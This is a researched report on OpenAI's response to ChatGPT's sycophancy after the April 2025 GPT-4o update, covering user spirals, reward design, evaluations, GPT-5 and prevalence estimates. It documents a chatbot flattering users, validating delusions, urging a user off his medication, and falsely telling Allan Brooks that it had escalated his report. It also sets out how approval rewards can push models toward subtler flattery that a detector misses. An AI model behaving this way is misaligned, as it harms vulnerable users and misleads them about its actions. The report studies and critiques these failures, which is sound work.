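# How OpenAI responded to ChatGPT's sycophancy and to users' delusional and spiritual spirals

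## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and why OpenAI's checks missed its sycophancy

The AI company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. By the spring of 2025, some 500 million people used it every week, and its default language model was GPT-4o. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

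By then some users had already spent weeks in conversations that convinced them they had made a secret discovery, received a divine mission or awakened a conscious being inside the software. Journalists came to use the term "delusional spiral", which is not a diagnosis, for exchanges in which chatbot and user reinforce a false belief. Over the following months OpenAI restated its aims for ChatGPT, replaced and then retrained the default model, estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and appointed a council of outside advisers.

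### What users reported

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received puzzling emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes the emails. It reports that the company's investigators at the time searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress.

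Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, is one of the best-documented cases. Kashmir Hill reported his story in *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (The New York Times, June 2025). Torres had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May, after a difficult breakup, he asked it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. The replies grew longer and more rapturous, and soon described him as one of the "Breakers," souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. Over the next week he chatted for up to 16 hours a day. ChatGPT advised him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and keep contact with other people to a minimum, and he did all of it. He asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-story building if he believed it completely, and ChatGPT told him he could.

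Torres eventually accused ChatGPT of lying, and it responded with a confession. According to the confession, it had manipulated him and 12 other people and was now undergoing a moral reformation. Torres believed that too. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who had tested chatbots as therapists, saw the confession as just more sycophancy, because Torres now wanted a scandal to expose and the replies gave him one.

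John Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, objected to the article's opening claim that ChatGPT had distorted Torres's sense of reality. He argued that Hill had shown that the chatbot fed Torres's delusions, but not what caused them. The objection is fair, because a single case cannot separate the chatbot's influence from other possible causes. Torres and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality, but he was emotionally fragile and already taking ketamine. But feeding a delusion can still do serious harm, and the transcript of more than 2,000 pages leaves little doubt about that.

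Some users' spirals began before the April update was released or after OpenAI withdrew it, which matters for judging the company's response. Torres's began in May, after the withdrawal. In March, a mother of two started asking ChatGPT for messages from a higher plane, and she came to regard one of the entities it voiced as her true partner. The same month, Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who had used ChatGPT for years without trouble, fell in love with a persona called Juliet. He later came to believe that OpenAI had killed her, and died when he charged at police with a knife. Rolling Stone collected similar accounts in early May. In one, which FlowingData's *when ai chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quotes, a teacher watched her partner of seven years fall under the influence of ChatGPT, which called him a "spiral starchild,"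 in four or five weeks.

Two accounts date the start of the trouble to before April 25 and link it to earlier product changes. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay based on a review of hundreds of Reddit accounts, dates the surge in "awakened" AI personas to the start of April and suggests that a March 27 update may have caused it. Maggie Harrison Dupré, in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, gives more weight to April 10, when ChatGPT became able to draw on all of a user's past conversations. Former users and relatives told her that the crises followed that change, and families have since cited it in lawsuits over GPT-4o. Both arguments rely on timing and on people who came forward or posted in public, so neither can establish the cause.

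### Why training on approval can produce flattery

The usual explanation of sycophancy starts with how companies train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict those choices. The second model's scores serve as a reward signal, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of reply that score highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the people comparing replies tend to prefer ones that agree with them, such replies will tend to score higher.

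Human raters slightly favor replies that match the user's beliefs. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, such as assertiveness and truthfulness, then fitted a regression to find which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature shifted the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percent. Raters also favored truthful replies.

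A slight lean can still grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model endorses the belief before this training. In their idealized model, training changes that probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here r is a reply's reward, β measures how hard training pushes toward high reward, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over replies that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over replies that do not, and Z is a positive constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. When β is small, this means that agreement earns more reward on average. When β is large, the highest rewards count for most of each average, so a few very highly rated flattering replies can raise sycophancy even where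 corrections score better on average. The factor p(1 − p) helps limit the rise when the model was already almost certain to correct the user, because it is then close to zero.

More recent work narrows the explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating, that ties were common, and that the widest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sycophancy in models before RLHF, although that result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. Training on approval data can make a model flatter users, but how much depends on which approvals a company collects and how heavily it weights them.

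### How OpenAI changed the reward

In April 2025 OpenAI began using a new kind of approval in training GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on May 2, describes the change and explains how the company updates ChatGPT. GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch in May 2024. For each one, engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them in a single model. They start with a pre-trained base model and use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and training makes the kinds that score higher on several reward signals more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public document on how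 its models should behave), and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the final model behaves.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

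That can happen without anyone choosing to reward flattery. In a hypothetical case, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model drafts a candid reply and a flattering one. Two signals score each draft from 0 to 1.

| | Primary signal | User approval | Total at weights 80/20 | Total at weights 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

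Training favors candor at an 80/20 weighting but flattery at 50/50, even though the drafts and their scores are the same. With these numbers, the order flips once the primary signal's weight drops below 62.5 percent. OpenAI did not give its real weights or the number of signals in the post, so outsiders cannot tell how far the balance moved.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not rule out other causes. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, gave another reason on X, saying that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message, or system prompt, contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In its May 2 post, OpenAI mentioned the system prompt only as part of the fix.

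### What the checks showed

OpenAI runs four kinds of check before a release. One is offline evaluation, which tests the model on fixed sets of prompts for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. In April, the offline results generally looked good, but none of the offline evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy, even though sycophancy was against OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

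Safety evaluations could stop a launch. They mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, but also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. For models that might be at the frontier, OpenAI adds tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It reported no warning from any of these evaluations, which is unsurprising because none tested how ChatGPT responds when a lonely person with no malicious intent asks whether he is a prophet.

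OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. If that training had taught the model to flatter, flattery would also have raised its score in the test.

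The remaining checks were spot checks, in which experienced staff talk with a model and judge how it feels. OpenAI informally calls them "vibe checks." Some testers said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good quantitative results and launched the update, a decision it called wrong in the May 2 post.

In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account of the same decision, engineers had built many candidates and narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety tests. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate of return had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update. Then Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and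 said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user too much. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

OpenAI's post says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in internal hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. This and the employees' account could both be true, since staff can discuss a problem on Slack without recording it as a test result, and OpenAI acknowledged long-running discussions of sycophancy in GPT-4o. But the employees say the team had identified the problem before the launch, while the post gives the impression that testers had only a vague unease. The accounts also differ on what outweighed the testers' concerns. OpenAI cites positive signals from users who tried the model. According to the employees, those signals included how often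 people came back, a measure with commercial value. Neither account names the person who approved the release.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Altman announced that it had improved both "intelligence and personality." Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly asked about a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected several more serious exchanges. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly. Another user reported that after an hour's conversation, ChatGPT began insisting that the user was a messenger from God.

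By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which didn't require retraining the model, and this softened much of the behavior. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored a version from late March that employees called GG. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an older version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. So when Torres was using ChatGPT in May, OpenAI had already reverted to a model that Altman considered too sycophantic. GG's release also fits the late-March date that *The Rise of Parasitic AI* proposes for the start of the surge, although the emails to Altman also arrived in March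 and some may predate GG.

### Two explanations and a list of promises

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which skewed the model toward replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous." It treated the problem largely as a fault in ChatGPT's default personality that could make users uncomfortable or distressed. It proposed general remedies: better training techniques and system prompts, more guardrails for honesty, wider testing before release, more evaluations, and a choice of personalities. It did not explain how the update had passed its checks.

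The May 2 post went much further. It described the training process, admitted that the company had overridden its testers, and acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI had noticed, it added, that people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. It promised to:

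- treat behavior problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even on indirect or qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests look good;
- build sycophancy evaluations into the deployment process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally;
- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision;
- add, in some cases, an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users try a model before launch;
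- measure more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block launches is the most important because it addresses the decision that went wrong. In April, some testers noticed the problem but could not stop the release. OpenAI set no threshold for blocking a launch, however, and did not say who would apply one. It also did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward. The closest it came was saying on April 29 that it would revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

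The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found the April 29 post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the follow-up, which he likened to a good engineering report on a service outage. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. He was also surprised that OpenAI had apparently never before used its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in this way, after collecting it for years. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy*, a newsletter item on the rollback, raised the harder problem that many users appeared to enjoy the flattery. A company that measures success by what users like will keep flattering them, whatever tests it adds.

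The Georgetown brief, which former technology officials at three US government agencies wrote in July 2025, was more critical. It cited departures from OpenAI's safety teams and reports of shortened safety testing in the months before the launch. Those facts may reflect the company's priorities, but they don't explain this failure well, because testers noticed the odd behavior and OpenAI released the model anyway. The brief's criticism on verification is stronger, because three months after the rollback OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them. OpenAI later reported lower sycophancy scores for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. The brief also included questions about who had authorized the April release, what threshold the model had needed to pass, and how OpenAI had told the model's users that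 their conversations might raise mental-health concerns. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions any direct notice to those users.

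## OpenAI's stated aims for ChatGPT and the case it made for GPT-5

On August 4, 2025, three months after its second account of the April update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company said it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that its goal was not to hold their attention. It added that less time in the product was often a sign of success. Its examples of good use included rehearsing a hard conversation with a boss and making sense of lab results.

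### What OpenAI admitted and changed

OpenAI conceded in the post that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It called these failures rare but gave no figure. On August 26, *Psychiatric Times* ran an article headlined "OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm," which welcomed the company's new candor but doubted its sincerity and accused it of putting profit before safety. The headline goes further than OpenAI's admission, which was only that the model had missed signs of trouble. But in conversations like Eugene Torres's, the chatbot also supplied much of the delusion, so better detection would help such users only if the model also stopped adding to their beliefs.

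The same day, OpenAI began showing a pop-up during long sessions to remind users that they had been chatting for a while and ask whether it was a good time for a break. The pop-up has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful." OpenAI did not say how long a session must last to trigger the message, and offered no evidence that people stop when they see it. Users can dismiss the reminder with one click, so it probably helps someone who has lost track of time more than someone who believes he is on a mission.

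The company also promised new behavior "soon" for high-stakes personal decisions, but gave no date. If a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer. This responds to one of the faults OpenAI had found in the April update, which urged people toward impulsive actions. But sometimes an honest reply requires an opinion, and a balanced list can be another way to avoid displeasing the user.

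OpenAI said it was developing tools to detect signs of distress so that ChatGPT could point users to evidence-based resources. It had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on scoring guides for long conversations, and it was planning the advisory group it appointed in October.

### Return visits as a measure of success

In the same post, OpenAI said it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. In OpenAI's view, the company and its users want the same thing, since people ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more and may decide to subscribe.

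For most uses that is plausible. People who get bad help with a spreadsheet go elsewhere, and counting return visits at least gives the company no reason to prolong conversations. But dependent users also return. Someone who asks for a recipe every evening and someone who chats for 16 hours a day, as Torres did, each count as one daily user. Although time spent is a poor goal for a chatbot, it is a useful warning sign because it would distinguish these two users. OpenAI has to track it anyway to know when to show a break reminder.

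The company already had evidence that people who use ChatGPT heavily aren't necessarily better off. In the fall of 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, on average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more, but it does make frequent use a doubtful sign that people are benefiting.

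Employees had argued about this for years. In 2020, they disagreed over Replika, an app that offered chatbot friends built on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought it risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that the decision in early 2023 to track how often people used it was also controversial, because colleagues asked why usage mattered. Krueger later told the two reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

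### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, three days after the post, and made it ChatGPT's default. GPT-5 is a system of several models. A router sends each question to either gpt-5-main, a fast model that answers most questions, or gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it replies.

OpenAI's quickest fix in April had been a new system prompt. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the release, the company acknowledged that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's replies less than further training does. For GPT-5 it therefore changed the training. It took conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal, whereas the April update had rewarded replies that users liked. In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5*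 (2025), OpenAI added that it had used examples that would normally lead to over-agreement and taught the model not to give in.

OpenAI reported these results:

| Test | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Change in sycophancy in early A/B tests | baseline | down 69% for free users, 75% for paid users | not reported |

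OpenAI designed the offline prompts to draw out sycophantic replies. The launch announcement gives the result as a fall from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent, so the score appears to be roughly the share of replies counted as sycophantic. Gpt-5-main scored 64 percent lower than GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking scored 72 percent lower. In the A/B tests, OpenAI scored a random sample of replies to real users.

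Both tests compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, which people were still using that summer, not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. The A/B figures are harder to interpret because OpenAI gave only the relative change. A fall of 75 percent could mean a drop from 8 percent of replies to 2 percent, or from 0.4 percent to 0.1 percent. OpenAI also did not explain who or what assigned the scores, how many replies it scored, or whether it kept the offline test conversations separate from those it trained on. If they overlapped, the offline score partly reflects how well the model had learned the test. This problem is less likely to affect the A/B tests, which used new conversations.

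Both tests also score replies one at a time, but a delusional spiral can develop over hundreds of messages, many of which would look merely supportive on their own. OpenAI acknowledged part of this gap in the system card, writing that it was still researching emotional dependency and mental distress and still working to "mature" its evaluations. It found both problems hard to measure, partly because they seemed rare. Microsoft's testers, who tried gpt-5-thinking before release, found room for improvement in how it detected and responded to some kinds of distress. OpenAI published the promised benchmarks on October 27 in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The August 15 version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in only 27 percent of difficult mental-health conversations.

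### Whether subtler flattery could survive

Sceptics raised a different objection, which is that training a model against a detector of flattery teaches it to avoid the flattery that the detector catches. Suppose that a reply's total reward is

a − λs

where a is how much users like the reply, s is the detector's sycophancy score and λ sets how heavily that score counts against it. Take three hypothetical replies to a user with a bad idea. A candid one has a = 0.5 and s = 0. An openly flattering one has a = 0.9 and s = 0.8. A third flatters more discreetly, with a = 0.8 and s = 0.1. With no penalty, open flattery wins. With λ = 1 the totals are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, so the discreet flatterer wins. Candor comes out ahead only when λ is above 3, and a penalty that heavy might also train away harmless warmth.

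How far this applies to GPT-5 depends on how heavily its training still weighted user approval. OpenAI said on August 4 that it had changed how it used feedback, but did not describe the change. It continued to train the router partly on which responses users preferred, although the router only decides which model answers.

A test by Surge AI, which provides human evaluations and training data to AI companies, offers some evidence against the strongest form of the objection. The company paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations on subjects such as life advice and venting, and to compare replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. They marked GPT-4o down for sycophancy 9 percent of the time and GPT-5 2 percent of the time. Because people made these judgments rather than OpenAI's scoring system, the improvement extends beyond whatever that system was built to catch. But the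 testers might also have missed flattery that was too subtle for the system to detect.

The same people preferred GPT-4o overall, by 48 percent to 43, with the rest tied. Surge called this a clear preference, but a gap of five points in 850 conversations could easily be chance. Some participants wrote that they found GPT-5 more useful and less gushing, while one wrote that GPT-4o felt like a friend who had sensed an emotional need. OpenAI had warned in its launch announcement that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied.

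### The protests and GPT-4o's return

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested within hours. In *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the newsletter Platformer quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life." Futurism collected other posts, including one from a user who wrote about the loss of GPT-4.5, "I lost my only friend overnight." Some of the anger was about performance. The router had failed for part of launch day, which OpenAI said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber."

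No more than about three days after launching GPT-5, OpenAI agreed to give GPT-4o back to subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly* puts the reversal within 24 hours of the launch, while Platformer dates Sam Altman's promise to restore the model to Sunday, August 10.

Altman discussed the episode in a long post on X, which Futurism also dates to that Sunday. (The copy in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* is dated August 11, probably because of a time difference.) In the text reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), he called the post his current thinking and not yet an official position. He wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technology, and that removing those models so suddenly had been a mistake. He said OpenAI had tracked this attachment for about a year and did not want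 its AI to reinforce delusions in mentally fragile users who were prone to them. He added that most users could distinguish reality from fiction or role-play, but a small percentage could not.

Altman's distinction was reasonable, but OpenAI could not yet reliably tell which users belonged to that small percentage. It restored GPT-4o to all Plus subscribers less than a week after conceding that the model had missed signs of delusion. On August 15, it made GPT-5 warmer because users had complained that the new model was too formal, and said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI later used this version of GPT-5 as the baseline for its mental-health tests.

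### Growth targets after the safer model

Outside researchers generally found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. It still could not detect harmful patterns that develop over a long conversation, as spirals do. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 responded markedly better in simulated crises, but still poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI retrained the default model in October, so the retraining may account for some of the improvement.

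In October, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all OpenAI employees, according to four of them who had access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

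That goal fits awkwardly with the August 4 post, which presented return visits as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. In October, OpenAI set a target for daily users while worrying that a less validating model was failing to win people over. The memo doesn't prove that OpenAI traded safety for growth, since a company can gain daily users honestly, with better answers or new features. But it gave the product team a reason to restore the warmth that some users missed. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement," but a count of daily users can't show whether someone came back out of need or dependence.

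In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues," and that ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend, as users had asked. Customers could choose a candid, quirky or friendly personality, and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. GPT-5 had launched with four optional personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI had said that all four met its internal standard on sycophancy, but it did not publish that standard.

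### The end of GPT-4o and the models of 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a base style such as Friendly and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but did not say how many people that was. It would be 800,000 if the total was the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025. The share was higher among paying users, since free users could not choose the model.

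In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that some users protested again and others began building their own versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on the planned date. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's API, according to the company's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

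OpenAI next changed ChatGPT's personality because GPT-5.2 Instant, the everyday model, could be overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. OpenAI described this tone as "cringe," according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’*. Its successor, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), arrived on March 3 with fewer caveats and a more natural conversational style. Training models to detect distress may have caused some of the earlier awkwardness, because greater sensitivity to distress also produces some false positives.

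Around the same time, OpenAI adopted tests that more closely resemble how spirals develop. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 5, 2026) describes long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which an artificial user reacts to each reply and tries to draw out a bad one. OpenAI checks every reply, not just the last, against its policies and reports the share that comply. GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than earlier models on all three subjects. The card's baseline safety evaluations don't include a separate sycophancy score like the one OpenAI published for GPT-5.

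GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same three simulations. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that its models should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with them, and that it trains Astra to refuse romantic role-play with users who appear to be under 18. It cautions that the simulations are deliberately difficult, so their error rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. It also says that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards.

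In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model," but the alignment results in the post concern computer tasks, unauthorized actions and false claims about the model's abilities, not flattery. In September, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, though the reporter's own five attempts to make it flatter and agree suggested otherwise. Five attempts are too few to settle the question, and neither the safety nor the health section of Astra's system card gives a sycophancy rate.

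## How OpenAI estimated signs of psychosis and mania and retrained its model

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy in which people may sleep little and act rashly.

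### What the estimate counts

Sam Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, and 0.07 percent of that is about 560,000 people a week. Different people may show signs in different weeks, so the number over a year could be much larger.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share shows signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users appear in more than one group, so adding the three figures would overstate the total.

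OpenAI based the estimate on what people typed, not on clinical examinations, so it isn't a count of diagnosed cases. It isn't a count of people harmed by ChatGPT either. Psychosis and mania occur without chatbots too, and the 560,000 could include a man who described his symptoms, got sensible advice and called his doctor. To estimate harm, OpenAI would need to know how users' beliefs changed during their conversations and how much ChatGPT's replies contributed.

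The estimate can also miss people whom ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI's internal guide to these conversations covers psychosis and mania and lists "isolated delusions" as a less severe signal. The 0.07 percent refers only to emergencies, so it might leave out someone who sleeps, works and talks normally but believes that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission.

Users of other companies' chatbots seem to have similar problems. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), a study of how earlier conversation affects models' replies to delusional beliefs, cites research that found comparable rates of severe "reality distortion potential" in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. However, that research measured a conversation's potential to distort beliefs, while OpenAI's estimate concerned users' symptoms.

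### Why rare conditions are hard to count

OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its figures a lot, and compared the problem to screening for a rare disease. A test for a condition that affects one person in 10,000 might be right for 99 percent of the people who have it and 99 percent of those who don't. Among a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 who have the condition and 9,999 of the 999,900 who don't. Only about 1 percent of the people flagged would have the condition.

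OpenAI's own system must do better than this, or else the company corrected for its errors, because the test in the example would flag 1 percent of users and OpenAI reported 0.07 percent. But a very accurate system could still be far off. If 0.07 percent is simply the share of users that the system flagged, either of these hypothetical cases would fit:

| Per million users | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
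| Users with real signs | 200 | 1,200 |
| Share of them that the system detects | 80% | 50% |
| Share of other users it correctly clears | 99.95% | 99.99% |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 500 | 100 |
| Total flagged | 660 (0.07%) | 700 (0.07%) |

The true rate is 0.02 percent in the first case and 0.12 percent in the second. At 800 million users, that is 160,000 people or 960,000. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases, but it did not publish its error rates. The estimate is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

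### The Allan Brooks transcript

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, is the kind of user the estimate could miss. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that he had spent about 300 hours over three weeks that May talking with ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the internet's security. Brooks had no history of mental illness. He repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and ChatGPT reassured him that he was not.

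Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, obtained the full transcript and analyzed it with classifiers, programs that label text, which OpenAI and MIT had released that March. In a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages, more than 85 percent showed unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90 percent affirmed that he was special. Adler also found that when Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him it had escalated the conversation for review inside OpenAI, which it had no way to do.

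One transcript can't show how common such replies are, and a good tutor may also agree with a student most of the time. But Adler measured what the chatbot contributed, which OpenAI's estimate leaves out. OpenAI already had tools that could have flagged this conversation while it was happening.

Adler published an opinion article in the Times the day after OpenAI released its figures. Irina Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, a commentary for Santa Clara University's ethics center, recalled his earlier warning that AI companies tend to share information that suggests they have mental health problems under control. She pointed to the subtitle of OpenAI's post, where the company advertised a 65 to 80 percent reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. The warning is reasonable, although the same post included the unflattering 0.07 percent estimate.

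### Routing and retraining

OpenAI first planned to send sensitive conversations to a different model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, the company said that a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking would soon take over when its system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models take longer to answer, but OpenAI's tests had shown that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

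On October 3, OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, its everyday model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that it handled conversations with distressed users as well as the reasoning model did, so OpenAI began routing those conversations to GPT-5 Instant to give quicker answers. The change applied to people who had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. A subscriber who had returned to GPT-4o could therefore get a reply from GPT-5 Instant when distressed, and would have to ask to find out which model had written it. This limited the danger of bringing GPT-4o back, but only when the system detected distress, which someone thrilled by a supposed discovery may not show.

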